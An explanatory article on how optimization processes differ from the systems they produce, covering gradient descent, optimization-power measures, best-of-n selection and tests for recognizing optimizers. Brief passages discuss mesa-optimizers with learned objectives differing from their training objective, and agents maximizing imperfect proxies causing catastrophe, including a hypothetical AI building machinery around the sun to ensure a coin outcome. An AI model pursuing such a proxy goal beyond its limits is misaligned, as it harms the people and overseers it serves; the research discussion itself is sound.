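# Optimization Processes and Optimized Systems: How Optimizers Differ from What They Produce

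## What is the difference between an optimization process and an optimized thing?

An optimization process searches or selects among possibilities so that the result ranks high by some criterion. Natural selection is one, and so is a computer program that looks for the shortest delivery route. An optimized system is what such a process produces, such as a wing or the route the program finds. Some optimized systems also optimize things themselves, but many do not. The distinction matters in biology because natural selection produced both engineers, who optimize things, and ferns, which do not. It matters in artificial intelligence because developers now build their most capable systems by running an automatic search and keeping what it finds. They choose the criterion for the search, but they do not write the resulting system line by line, and they often know little about how it works inside.

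### A lock with 20 switches

A lock has 20 switches, each of which can be up or down, and exactly one of the $2^{20}$, or 1,048,576, possible settings opens it. A short computer program sets the switches, tries the handle and, if the door stays shut, moves on to the next setting. At one try a second, this takes at most about twelve days, and about six on average. When the door opens, the program prints the setting on a card and stops.

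The 1,048,576 settings are the search space, the set of possibilities the process chooses among. The objective is the criterion that ranks them. Here it is crude, giving 1 to the setting that opens the lock and 0 to every other setting. The search consists of trying one setting after another, and the card holds the result.

The program and the card both open this lock, but the card is much better because anyone who can read it gets in on the first try. If a locksmith changes the setting, the card becomes useless, because the old setting gives almost no information about the new one. Running the program again still opens the door within twelve days. The program depends on less than the card does, since it requires only that the lock have 20 switches and one working setting, whichever that is.

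Even so, the program may well fail if someone adds a 21st switch, until it is rewritten. We can ask of any process how far its starting conditions can change before its results stop being good. A commenter in *seq rerun optimization*, a 2012 thread on the discussion site LessWrong, asked this about an oil refinery. If the refinery has sensors that detect heavier or more sulfurous crude and adjust the processing, it does some optimizing of its own. The commenter suggested that the refinery may be "just a big dumb tool" if human operators turn all the valves.

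### Training as a search over weights

A neural network is a calculation with many adjustable numbers, which researchers call weights. Data enter as numbers, pass through several layers of simple units, and come out as other numbers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by its weights, adds the results and a constant, and passes on the total.

Donner, Geary and colleagues (2026), in *Build Your Own Neural Network From Scratch*, explain this with a cartoon network that tells dogs from humans. Three of its units register paws, a head of hair and two legs, and for one picture their values are 0.17, 0.76 and 0.98. The "human" unit gives these inputs weights of 0.2, 10 and 12.7, for a total of about 20.1. The "dog" unit gives them weights of 18, 0.05 and 0.05, for a total of about 3.1. Each unit then subtracts a threshold (9 for human, 5 for dog) and replaces a negative result with zero. The network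 answers "human" because that unit ends at about 11.1 and "dog" ends at zero. Different weights could produce a different answer for the same picture. Donner and colleagues caution that in real networks nobody assigns a unit to paws in advance, and the network picks up patterns that people may later recognize as features.

Developers do not usually choose the weights by hand. They choose a loss, a number that is large when the network's outputs are bad, and let a procedure called gradient descent reduce it. For each weight the procedure works out how the loss would change if that weight rose slightly, and then it moves the weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

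$$w \leftarrow w - \alpha \frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

Here $w$ is a weight, $L$ the loss and $\alpha$ the size of the step. Suppose there is only one weight, the loss is $(w-3)^2$ and $\alpha$ is 0.1. If $w$ starts at 0, the slope is −6, so the weight moves to 0.6. There the slope is −4.8, so the weight moves to 1.08. Each further step brings it closer to 3, where the loss is zero. Training a network means doing this for all the weights at once, repeatedly.

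Some networks have to act, and there may be no list of right answers to compare their actions with. Such a network represents a policy, a rule that gives an action for every situation. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026) contains a small example, in which a simulated vehicle stands on a hilly track. The network receives the vehicle's position and velocity and passes them through two layers of 64 units to three outputs, one each for pushing left, pushing right and doing nothing. The policy takes the action with the largest output. The network has 4,547 weights, counting the constants.

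The simulation gives a reward, or score, after each step instead of supplying right answers. On this track the reward is always −1, so a run that ends sooner has a better total. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes a common way to train on such scores. The training program lets the current policy act and records each situation, the action taken and the total reward that followed. It then adjusts the weights to make each recorded action more probable in that situation, in proportion to the total; a negative total makes the action less probable. This adjustment increases an objective, and reversing the objective's sign gives a loss that ordinary gradient descent can minimize.

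This example has the same parts as the lock example. The search space is the set of all possible values for the 4,547 weights, the objective is low loss or high reward, gradient descent does the searching, and the finished weights are the stored result. But a wrong lock setting doesn't show which switch to move, so the program has to try settings one by one, whereas the slope of the loss gives a direction for every weight at each step. Without the slope, the search would be hopeless, because even if each weight could take only two values, there would be $2^{4547}$ combinations, a number with 1,369 digits.

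The same kind of product can also come from a quite different process. *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (2026) describes a method in which a large language model, a network trained to produce text, writes the weights of a policy network directly as numbers. In *Same Fix, Different Weights*, the experimenters give Claude, Anthropic's language model, the weights of the small network and a record of one run, and ask it to change the weights so that the policy succeeds as often as possible. What a network computes depends on the numbers in its file, so two files with the same 4,547 numbers give the same policy, whether gradient descent or Claude produced them.

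### "Optimized to" and "optimizes for"

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, distinguish what a system is *optimized to* do from what it *optimizes for*. The first is its purpose, which comes from the process that selected it. The second is its goal, if it has one. Every trained AI system has a purpose in this sense, but whether it also has a goal depends on what it does internally. The card from the lock example is optimized to open the door but doesn't optimize for anything. The program that printed the card also has a purpose, since somebody wrote it to open locks, but it optimizes for an open door as well, because it tries settings and keeps the one that scores.

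The small policy network covers more cases than the card because it gives an action for every position and velocity. After training, however, its weights stay fixed. When people use the finished network, it computes an action by multiplying and adding, and the reward plays no part in the calculation. Someone could delete the reward from the simulation and the vehicle would move exactly as before. Hubinger and colleagues make the same point about learned systems in general, whose output after training no longer depends directly on the criterion used to select them.

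A network could still contain a search of its own. For instance, it might predict the results of several plans and choose the one with the best prediction. There would then be two optimizers. Hubinger and colleagues call the process that produced the network, usually gradient descent, the *base optimizer*, and its criterion the base objective. They define an optimizer as a system that runs an internal search, and they call a learned network that does this a *mesa-optimizer* and the criterion of its search the mesa-objective. Programmers write the base objective, but the mesa-objective is whatever criterion the base optimizer found that gave good results in training.

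The prefix "mesa" is meant as the opposite of "meta". In meta-optimization, engineers place a second optimizer above the first, such as a program that tunes gradient descent. Hubinger explained in a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, that he and his co-authors wanted a word for an optimizer that appears one level below the one the engineers run. They use "mesa-optimizer" for the whole network, considered as an algorithm that searches, rather than for a smaller agent inside it. They dropped an older name, "optimization daemon", which came out of discussions of humans and evolution, partly because it makes the optimizer sound like a person.

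Being optimized and optimizing are thus independent of each other, and all four combinations exist:

| | Does not optimize | Optimizes |
|---|---|---|
| **No optimization process designed it** | a rock | natural selection |
| **An optimization process designed it** | a car; the card | a human; a chess program; the program that opens the lock |

In *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist whose essays supplied much of this subject's vocabulary, called natural selection an accidental optimization process. It began without any earlier search to design it, and it works badly by the standards of a human engineer. He called humans, by contrast, "optimized optimizers". He allowed that natural selection is no longer wholly undesigned, because a few of its products, including cells, DNA and sexual recombination, changed how evolution itself proceeds.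 Such changes are rare enough that biologists use them to divide the history of life.

The distinction between optimizers and optimized things is less sharp than a table makes it look. Hubinger and colleagues class plants as optimized things that don't optimize, since they are bundles of rules that evolution selected in advance, and humans as optimizers. Many animals fall somewhere between. Yudkowsky observed that a beaver builds dams but did not work out how to build them, and could not work out how to build a beehive. A cat's brain learns during the cat's life, so it does some optimizing, but what it learns doesn't accumulate because it is lost when the cat dies.

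### Optimized but not optimal

An optimized thing need not be the best possible one. *Optimization* (Yudkowsky, 2008) illustrates this with a Toyota Corolla, which consists of something like $10^{29}$ atoms. Almost none of the ways to arrange those atoms would make a vehicle, and even shuffling the parts of the air conditioner would almost always break it. The designers therefore had to hit a tiny target in an enormous space of possible arrangements. Yudkowsky went on to measure the smallness of the target in bits, which he called optimization power. But the same space also contains vehicles that are faster, safer and more fuel-efficient, so the Corolla is optimized but not optimal. Yudkowsky did not mean this as praise of the car, and said the same holds for a Hillman Minx.

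The card from the lock example is both optimized and optimal, because only one setting has the top score and the search continued until it found that setting. This is unusual. For example, engineers decide when to stop gradient descent, and they seldom have proof that no better weights exist.

The Corolla example also shows that "optimized" is short for "optimized according to some ranking". Yudkowsky ranked the arrangements of atoms from a human user's point of view. A scrap dealer who pays by weight would have no reason to prefer the car to a heap of the same atoms.

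### Where the vocabulary came from

Computer science already used the word in a narrow sense. Flint (2020) notes in *The ground of optimization* that an optimization algorithm is a program that outputs an exact or approximate solution to an optimization problem, which includes an objective function to maximize or minimize. The program that opens the lock fits this definition well, but natural selection does not, because nobody wrote it and it has no output device.

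Yudkowsky wanted a term that covered both human intelligence and natural selection. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) apologized for the phrase "Artificial Intelligence" and said that "Really Powerful Optimization Process" would be more accurate. *My Naturalistic Awakening* (2008) describes how he arrived at the idea. For some time he had treated intelligence and natural selection as opposites, one with foresight and the other without. Then, while drafting a science-fiction story, he invented a device that neither thought nor evolved but physically restricted which outcomes could happen. He compared the three and decided that each squeezes the future into a narrow region of what is possible. He avoided the word "goal" because it is a mental term, which leads people to imagine an agent that wants something and might change its mind.

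Yudkowsky had another reason for saying "optimization process" rather than "optimizer", which came up in the comments under *Optimization*. A reader called Will pointed out that a car's quality depends on much more than the person who builds it. With a workshop, the internet and a junkyard, he might build some sort of motor vehicle, but on a desert island he could manage only a litter or perhaps a wooden bicycle. In what is evidently his reply, Yudkowsky wrote that he said "optimization processes" for exactly this reason, and also to describe natural selection. A nuclear power plant requires an economy and a history of science, and no one person or crew could produce it alone. The word "optimizer" suggests that a single thing does the work, which is not true in these cases.

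*Optimizer*, a page on the research wiki of the group Dovetail, makes the same complaint about the ending "-er" but gives a condition that justifies the word. If two situations differ only in one region, and optimization happens in one but not the other, that is good evidence for crediting the optimization to that region. The door stays shut if the program is wiped from the computer beside the lock, so the program qualifies as an optimizer. Natural selection has no such region, because it consists of whole populations living and dying in their surroundings.

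Writers still use "optimizer" in different senses. *Two senses of "optimizer"* (Skalse, 2019) distinguishes a system that solves a computational optimization problem from one that pushes its environment in a certain direction. A program that solves equations for a factory's planning department is an optimizer in the first sense, even if nobody reads the answer. A human is an optimizer in the second sense, whatever algorithm the brain may run.

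## How is optimization measured, and which process gets the credit?

The best-known measure of optimization is the smallness of the target that a process hits. Yudkowsky proposed it in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), and most later proposals set out to repair it. It requires a ranking of the possible outcomes and a way of counting them. The calculation has four steps:

1. Rank all the outcomes from worst to best.
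2. Count the outcomes that are at least as good as the one the process reached, including that one.
3. Divide by the total number of outcomes.
4. Take the negative base-2 logarithm of the result.

$$\mathrm{OP}(x) = -\log_2 \frac{|\{y \in \Omega : y \succeq x\}|}{|\Omega|}$$

Here $\Omega$ is the set of all outcomes, $x$ is the outcome reached, and $y \succeq x$ means that $y$ ranks at least as high as $x$. Optimization is measured in bits, and each additional bit means the target is half as large. A process that reaches the second-best of eight outcomes has hit a target covering 2/8 of the space, which is 2 bits. Reaching the best outcome means hitting 1/8 of the space, which is 3 bits.

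Only one of the lock's 1,048,576 settings opens it, so an open door scores $-\log_2(1/1{,}048{,}576) = 20$ bits. The other settings all tie for last place, so every setting is at least as good as they are, the fraction is 1, and they score 0 bits. Even a setting with 19 switches right scores 0 bits, because the crude objective ranks it no higher than the rest. If the objective were the number of correct switches, only 21 settings would be at least as good as that near miss (the 20 settings with one switch wrong and the correct one), and it would score about 15.6 bits.

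Yudkowsky used a logarithm because the fractions are often tiny. Someone who shuffled the letters of a book would need far more than a trillion tries to get a play as good as Shakespeare's. Logarithms also let us add the bits for independent achievements. The chance of opening two such locks with one random try at each is $2^{-40}$, so opening both counts as 40 bits of optimization.

### Crediting the program or the card

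The 20 bits belong to the open door. The figure is the same whether the program found the setting, a visitor read it off the card or a child hit on it by luck. To credit a particular process, we have to compare the outcome with what would probably have happened without it. A summary of Yudkowsky's essay, reprinted in *[SEQ RERUN] Measuring Optimization Power* (2012), defines power in this way, as the improbability that the goals of a process would come about in its absence. A probability then takes the place of the count:

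$$\mathrm{OP}_p(x) = -\log_2 \sum_{y \succeq x} p(y)$$

Here $p$ is the default distribution, which gives the probability of each outcome if the process does not run. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (MacDermott, 2023) recommends this version even when the outcomes are few enough to count. The two formulas agree if the outcomes are equally likely by default.

Suppose that without the program, a visitor would set the switches once, at random. The door would then open with probability one in 1,048,576, so the program gets 20 bits for opening it. Now suppose the card is on the table and the visitor would copy it correctly 95 times in 100. If the program still runs and opens the door, it gets $-\log_2 0.95$, or about 0.07 bits, because the baseline has changed even though the program did the same thing. If a locksmith has since changed the setting, the card doesn't help the visitor, and the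 program gets about 20 bits again.

We can also measure the card against a room without a card, and then the card gets the 20 bits. But adding these to the program's 20 would count the same bits twice, since the door opened only once and the card shows the right setting only because the program found it. Measured against a baseline from before the search, the program and the card together get 20 bits.

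A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* imagined someone telling the village idiot the password to an enormous abandoned bank account. The idiot could then bring about far more of what he wants than Einstein could, though he would be no smarter than before. The commenter concluded that optimization power is not what people ordinarily mean by intelligence.

Credit is harder to divide when the adviser and the person who acts are both capable. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) considers an oracle, an AI system that can affect the world only through messages to a human. The paper requires any measure of power in this setting to track the ability to change outcomes, rather than the luck of having good outcomes within reach. The measure must be exactly zero when the oracle's messages have no causal effect, and it must equal the power of an agent that acts directly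 when the human always obeys. A single measure applied to both parties might credit the oracle with the human's own resourcefulness, so the paper defines each party's power separately.

All these comparisons require imagining the world without one process, which is sometimes hard. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, a friend drives a visitor to the airport through a city the visitor doesn't know. A natural baseline is a driver who turns at random at each junction, but the visitor expects to arrive on time whichever turns the friend takes. To construct the baseline, the visitor must imagine the trip without the friend's skill but with everything else unchanged, which requires already knowing where the skill is. The measure is therefore better for checking a claim about a known optimizer than for finding an unknown one.

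### One program and many games

The question of credit also arises with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Yudkowsky remarked that its programmers had to do their optimization only once, whereas the program has to optimize each game afresh. Suppose that random legal moves would beat a certain opponent once in $2^{100}$ games. One win then represents 100 bits of optimization, and fifty wins represent 5,000, because the bits of independent games add up, even though the programmers wrote the program only once. The same distinction applies to the lock program, which somebody perhaps wrote in an afternoon but which needs up to twelve days for every new lock.

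Yudkowsky brought this up to explain why optimization power differs from what impresses people. Someone who can see how to write a program that produces many solutions will be no more impressed by all the solutions together than by the writing of the program. A commenter called Toby pursued the point by comparing two tasks. The first is to output ten million binary digits with no two neighbours different. Only all zeros or all ones will work, which is two solutions out of $2^{10{,}000{,}000}$, or 9,999,999 bits of optimization. The second is to output ten million digits that form an MP3 file of a pleasant song. This task has vastly more solutions and so requires fewer bits, yet it seems much harder. Yudkowsky replied that the first task looks easy because a human immediately sees the short program that solves it. For anyone who could only submit random strings and be told "right" or "wrong",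 it would in fact be harder than the song.

I find this reply convincing as a defence of the formula, but it implies that the number of bits is a poor measure of how hard a task is for a particular solver.

Another commenter noticed that the total grows whenever the solver runs again. A robot that solves a small puzzle worth 3 bits has a total of 6 bits after solving it twice, though it is no stronger. The commenter proposed using the total to measure the amount of optimization exerted, and the average over many runs to measure the robot's power.

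### Baselines and resources

The LessWrong wiki assigned 19.9 bits of optimization to any solution that would take a million random tries to match, without explaining how to make the tries. In *How to measure optimisation power* (2012), the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong asked what a "random try" is. The answer can change the figure a great deal. Suppose a program prints a whole number and ranks smaller numbers as better, so it always prints 0. If the printer has room for ten digits, there are $10^{10}$ possible outputs and the 0 scores 33.2 bits. With room for twenty digits, the same 0 scores 66.4 bits, because the program could have printed many more numbers that are worse.

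A default distribution removes the arbitrary count, but someone has to choose the distribution. A commenter under *Towards Measures of Optimisation* pointed out that a taco is easy to get in Berkeley and hard to get in a desert, and a good default would reflect this. The commenter thought that finding such a default is basically the whole problem, since we would already have to know which things are hard to get where. Another reader objected that no outcome would surprise someone who knew everything, so nothing would count as an optimizer. But the formula measures how surprised a person would be if they believed no optimizer was present, whatever the person doing the calculation knows.

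People also shift the baseline without noticing. Yudkowsky observed that a solution a human finds effortlessly seems probable to that human, and so seems to require little optimization, even if a chimpanzee could never find it. He thought this was one reason people said AI had made no progress. They measured programs against what is obvious to a person, and the programs of 2008 often fell short of that.

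The formula does not include resources. The program may take twelve days and the visitor with the card a few seconds, but both end with a 20-bit outcome. An exhaustive search always gets the highest score if it has enough time. The formula also leaves out the shape of the search space. One commenter compared a landscape with a single hill to one with many. If both are the same size, the highest point is equally improbable in both, but a climber who always goes uphill will reach it only in the first. Another commenter imagined an AI whose only goal is that a certain coin does not come up heads on its next toss. The AI could vaporize the coin and build a shell of machinery around the sun to make sure the coin was gone, and it would still score slightly less than 1 bit.

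The usual fix is to divide by resources or time. To measure intelligence, Yudkowsky suggested dividing optimization power by the resources used, while Dovetail uses the term "optimization power" only for optimization per unit of time. By Dovetail's definition, the lock program has at least 1.6 bits a day and the visitor with the card has several bits a second. But dividing doesn't solve the baseline problem, and the visitor's high rate still depends on a search that the visitor didn't do.

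### Rankings and utilities

Yudkowsky's formula uses only the order of the outcomes, so the size of the differences between them has no effect. As a result, a gamble can score higher than a certain outcome that is worth more on average. For example, three outcomes might be equally likely by default and worth 0, 3 and 4 to somebody. One action gives the middle outcome for certain. Two of the three outcomes are at least that good, so the action scores $-\log_2(2/3)$, or 0.58 bits. A second action gives the worst outcome or the best with equal probability. The worst scores 0 bits and the best 1.58, for an average of 0.79. The second action has the higher score, although its average value is 2 and the first action's is 3.

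To account for the differences, we need a utility function, which gives each outcome a number so that the person prefers whichever gamble has the higher average. Multiplying all the numbers by a positive constant, or adding a constant to them, doesn't change any choice, much as a temperature can be given in Celsius or Fahrenheit. A measure of optimization should therefore stay the same under these changes.

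*Towards Measures of Optimisation* tries a formula that satisfies this requirement. It weights each outcome by how much better it is than the worst outcome, $x_w$:

$$\mathrm{OP}_u(x) = -\log_2 \frac{\sum_{u(y)\ge u(x)} p(y)\,(u(y)-u(x_w))}{\sum_y p(y)\,(u(y)-u(x_w))}$$

With the three outcomes above, the best one scores $-\log_2(4/7)$, or 0.81 bits. If we add a fourth outcome with a utility of −1,000 and a probability of zero, the best outcome scores 1.58 bits, though the real possibilities haven't changed. MacDermott writes that an invented outcome like this can make the score arbitrarily low. With this formula, it instead moves the score towards Yudkowsky's original figure, because the differences in utility between the real outcomes become negligible compared with their distance from the invented one. The objection still holds, since an impossible outcome shouldn't affect the score.

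John Wentworth, a researcher on the theory of agents, measured optimization in bits differently. He turned the utilities into a probability distribution in which an outcome with utility $u(x)$ has a probability proportional to $2^{u(x)}$. Maximizing expected utility is then equivalent to minimizing the average number of bits needed to describe the outcome in a code built for that distribution. MacDermott shows, however, that the number of bits one action saves over another equals the difference in their expected utilities, so doubling all the utilities doubles the bits.

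Alex Altair, another researcher, thinks that optimization does not need utilities. In his view, a process optimizes if it moves a system's state up a ranking. Only an agent that has to choose between gambles needs numbers, and neither natural selection nor gradient descent makes such choices. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024) raises a difficulty for this view. If we want to rate a whole history instead of its final state, a ranking alone lets us find the worst or median moment but not take an average. Which moment to use is then another arbitrary choice.

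### Six conditions that lead back to expected utility

By August 2023 the search for a utility-based measure had produced a negative result. It concerns a score that depends on the default distribution $p$, the distribution $p_a$ that an action $a$ brings about, and the utility function $u$. Six conditions look reasonable for such a score:

- Small changes in the probabilities or utilities make only small changes in the score.
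- Multiplying all the utilities by the same positive number makes no difference.
- Adding the same number to all the utilities makes no difference.
- An action that leaves expected utility at its default level scores zero.
- An action with higher expected utility scores higher.
- If a coin decides between two actions, the score is the average of their two scores, weighted by the probabilities of the coin.

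These conditions do not contradict each other, but only a form of expected utility satisfies them all. By the averaging condition, the score of an action is the average of separate scores for its possible outcomes. By the condition on higher expected utility, these averages must rank all gambles exactly as the utilities do. A theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern then implies that the outcome scores are the original utilities, stretched and shifted. The condition on default levels fixes the zero point. A simple example is

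$$\mathrm{OP}(p, p_a, u) = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{p_a}[u] - \mathbb{E}_p[u]}{u(x_1) - u(x_2)}$$

where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are two reference outcomes, the first better than the second. If these are an open and a shut door, anyone who is certain to open the 20-switch lock scores almost exactly 1. For a lock with two switches the score is 0.75. The difference between a target of one in a million and one in four has nearly disappeared.

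The result is thus an "impossibility" only if we add a seventh, informal condition, that the measure should be interesting and not merely repeat expected utility. Even then, the proof leaves open some possible measures, because the stretching factor may depend on $p$ and $u$ in a more complicated way than in this example. We can also question the formal conditions. Robbing someone and getting away with it may be harder than finding a menial job but bring in less money. If we are measuring difficulty, it is not clear why the robbery should score lower. Scoring it lower makes sense only if we want to credit useful results.

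Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician who works on the theory of agents, proposed giving up the averaging condition. His score is the smallest disturbance of the default that would do at least as well as the action did:

$$\mathrm{OP}^{+}(p, p_a, u) = \min_{p' :\, \mathbb{E}_{p'}[u] \,\ge\, \mathbb{E}_{p_a}[u]} D_{KL}(p \,\|\, p')$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $D_{KL}$, measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. Changes that serve no purpose add nothing to an action's score. If an action makes things worse, its score is negative, and a matching formula gives the size as the disturbance needed to get back to the default level. The combined score satisfies the other five conditions, but it gives strange results for the lock. A process that opens the door half the time scores about 1 bit, one that opens it 99 times in 100 scores about 6.6, and one that never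 fails scores infinitely many. The score depends more on reliability than on how small the target is. If the two distributions were in the opposite order, certain success would score the familiar 20 bits.

### Power as an assumption and power as a range of options

Some recent papers on AI risk avoid the problem of measuring optimization power by treating it as a given. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) defines an optimizer as a rule that takes a value function $g$, an initial distribution $p$ and a number $k$, and returns a new distribution. At $k=0$ the distribution does not change. As $k$ grows, probability concentrates on high-value states, and the expected value approaches the highest possible. One such rule multiplies the probability of each state $x$ by $2^{k g(x)}$ and rescales the total to 1. If $g$ is 1 for an open door and 0 for a shut one, the 20-switch lock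 opens about half the time at $k=20$ and 99.9% of the time at $k=30$.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) has a similar parameter, $\lambda$, which it interprets as optimization pressure. A lower $\lambda$ keeps the agent closer to a baseline, which is a uniform distribution over policies. The paper uses this to study an agent that maximizes an imperfect stand-in for what people want. With enough capability, the agent brings about a catastrophe unless the stand-in contains an astronomical number of bits. If the agent's capability is limited tightly enough, there is a stand-in for which it improves on the present state of affairs. Both papers can prove theorems about more and less powerful optimizers, but neither definition includes a way to find $k$ or $\lambda$ for an actual machine.

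A further possibility is to count what someone could bring about instead of what happened. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) does this for humans. For a fully rational person who makes a single choice and might want any of the outcomes, its measure is

$$W = \log_2 \sum_s \max_a P(s \mid a)^{\zeta}$$

For each outcome $s$, the sum uses the action $a$ that makes it most likely, and the exponent $\zeta$ adjusts the weight of unreliable options. If the person can reliably produce any of eight outcomes, $W$ is 3 bits. A visitor with the card can have the door open or shut, so $W$ is 1 bit, however many switches the lock has. This suits a measure of freedom, but $W$ doesn't count the 20 bits of search. There is still no agreed definition of optimization, and Dovetail lists finding one among its core research problems in *Defining optimization*.

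### How much selection can buy

Yudkowsky's bits are still useful for estimating how many candidates a search needs to try. If a process draws $2^k$ candidates at random and keeps the best, the result scores about $k$ bits. So 1,024 candidates give about 10 bits, and each further bit requires twice as many candidates. The exact average for 1,024 is nearer 10.8 if there are no ties. Even a single random draw averages 1.4 bits, because a lucky draw can score many bits and no draw can score below zero.

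Developers use this kind of selection on language models. In best-of-$n$ sampling, a model writes $n$ answers to the same request, and a second program scores them and keeps the best. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024) works out that the winner beats a fresh answer, by the same scoring, with probability $n/(n+1)$. The KL divergence between the winners and the model's ordinary answers is about

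$$\ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

in natural units, each worth 1.44 bits. Sixteen answers give a winning rate of 94% and a divergence of about 2.6 bits. With 1,024 answers the rate is 99.9%, but the divergence is still only about 8.6 bits. A single answer has a divergence of zero, as it should, since there has been no selection. According to *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024), the formula is strictly an upper bound, because a model has a limited stock of distinct answers and may repeat itself.

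Wentworth drew a practical conclusion from this arithmetic in *Selection Has A Quality Ceiling* (2021), which is about hiring. A test that half the population passes is worth one bit. If an employer wants above-median skill in both mathematics and writing, and the two are independent, one person in four qualifies, which is two bits. The top 1/32 in writing takes five bits, and a one-in-a-million expert takes about twenty. An employer who wants $k$ bits must test about $2^k$ people to find one. Wentworth put the ceiling at about 34 bits, because there are only about ten billion people to test. (The exact logarithm of ten billion is 33.2.)

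Training has no such ceiling in principle, because the time needed for separate skills adds up instead of multiplying. Suppose an employer wants someone who is above the median in 40 independent skills. Selection would require about 1.1 trillion people, over a hundred times as many as exist, while training would require one person to take 40 courses. Wentworth acknowledged that real skills are correlated, which reduces the number of people needed, but he thought the correlations too weak to remove the exponential growth. His argument also depends on somebody knowing how to teach the skills.

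If the lock clicked whenever a switch moved into the right position, a visitor could set the switches one at a time and open the door in about 20 moves, instead of up to 1,048,576 tries. The outcome would still count as 20 bits of optimization. The slope of the loss gives gradient descent the same kind of feedback.

Wentworth thinks schools and companies still mostly select people rather than train them. He suggested that this is because systematic training requires a test of whether the training works. An institution with such a test can just use it to pick people, which is probably cheaper as long as it needs only a few bits of optimization.

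## Can an optimizer be recognized by what it does?

To credit a process with an outcome, we compare the outcome with what would have happened without the process. This suggests a simple test for optimizers, but the test is too broad. Under it, a thing optimizes whatever would score much lower if the thing were absent or did something random instead. The program that opens the 20-switch lock passes, because without it the door would almost certainly stay shut. The card with the setting on it passes for the same reason, though it is only a piece of paper.

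In 2018 Daniel Filan, an AI safety researcher, published two counterexamples to this test. The first, which Abram Demski thought of in a conversation with him, is a water bottle's cap. Without the cap the water would evaporate or spill, so by this test the cap optimizes for water staying in the bottle. Filan thought this was wrong, because the cap is just a rigid object whose designer wanted the water to stay in.

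The second counterexample is Filan's liver. If it stopped working, he would die and earn nothing, so his bank balance would be much lower. It is also hard to think of anything the liver could do differently that would make him richer, if the rest of his body stayed the same. By the simple test, the liver is therefore an excellent optimizer of his bank balance, although its job is to break down toxins, make proteins and produce chemicals for digestion. Filan later added that a liver may well optimize something, since it helps keep the body in a steady state, but he denied that it optimizes income.

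A commenter suggested that passing the test may show that a thing is downstream from an optimizer, not that it is one, since human designers made the cap and natural selection shaped the liver. Filan answered that the revised test still gives wrong results. Holiday Inns couldn't exist without the earth's crust, but nothing that aimed at hotels produced the crust, and nothing that aimed at a high bank balance produced his liver. The commenter then added that the thing must come causally after the optimizer. This excludes the crust, which is older than any hotel chain, and seems to exclude the liver, which grew before its owner wanted money. But to apply this condition, we must already know which optimizers exist and what they aim at, which is what we were supposed to learn from the test.

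Another suggestion was to look at how an effect comes about. The liver affects the bank balance only by affecting Filan's health, so we might call it a health optimizer instead. But it affects his health only by acting on particular molecules, and by the same reasoning everything optimizes for exactly the physical effects it has. The commenter who made the suggestion saw this problem and proposed a penalty on complicated descriptions, which would favor "health" over a long list of molecules.

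### Which description is shorter

A different test also relies on a preference for short descriptions. The philosopher Daniel Dennett observed that we can predict a thing's behaviour in more than one way. In what he called the physical stance, we use the laws of physics and what we know about how the thing is built. In the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent and expect it to do whatever it believes will satisfy its desires. "She wants to win" is far more useful than physics for predicting a chess player's moves, but "it wants to reach the ground" is a poor explanation of a falling stone because it leaves out why the stone follows a parabola. Under Yudkowsky's similar test, a thing is an optimizer if assuming a goal gives a shorter description of its behaviour than a mechanical account does. The bottle cap fails because "a rigid object of this shape" is short and accounts for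 everything it does.

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned this idea into a calculation. An observer watches a system receive inputs $x$ and produce actions $y$, and starts by giving equal probability to two hypotheses. A device follows a rule that leads from inputs to actions, while an agent chooses actions that score well by some utility function. Bayes' rule then gives

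$$P(\text{agent}\mid x,y)=\frac{M_g(y\mid x)}{M_g(y\mid x)+M_d(y\mid x)}$$

where $M_g$ is the probability of the observed actions under the agent hypothesis, averaged over possible goals, and $M_d$ is their probability under the device hypothesis, averaged over possible rules.

They tried this on a triangle that moves through a small grid world with walls and four coloured balloons. Under the agent hypothesis, the triangle was trying to reach one of the balloons but could make mistakes. Under the device hypothesis, it followed a rule that chose each move from the previous move and the kind of cell in front. There are about 280 trillion such rules, even without randomness. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds were over 200 million to one that it was a device. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the odds were about 940 to one that it was an agent. A clumsy trip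 to the blue balloon, which took 66 steps when 36 would have been enough, still gave odds of about 98,000 to one for an agent, because that balloon was so hard to reach by following a simple rule.

In another run, the triangle headed for one balloon, turned away before reaching it and went to the green one. When the observer assumed that agents have fixed goals, the odds were about a trillion to one that the triangle was a device. When the observer allowed for agents that occasionally change their goals, the odds were about 700 trillion to one that it was an agent. The path was the same both times, so the verdict depended on which kinds of agent the observer had considered.

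The test also does not separate optimizers from things that something else has optimized. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players of Go, contains a policy network that plays at a high level even without searching through future moves. As Orseau and colleagues point out, a mechanical description of this network would be a long list of apparently arbitrary weights, whereas "it wants to win at the game of go" is very short. There is therefore a strong case for taking the intentional stance toward the network, even though the network only reacts to the position on the board.

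Filan objected that the test fails for anyone who has the source code, because they can compute the behaviour mechanically and gain nothing by assuming a goal. In the grid world, an observer with the triangle's program could predict every move with certainty, so the run to the magenta balloon would have a probability of 1 under the device hypothesis. The odds would shift from 940 to one in favour of an agent to about 80,000 to one in favour of a device, even if the program were a search for the shortest path.

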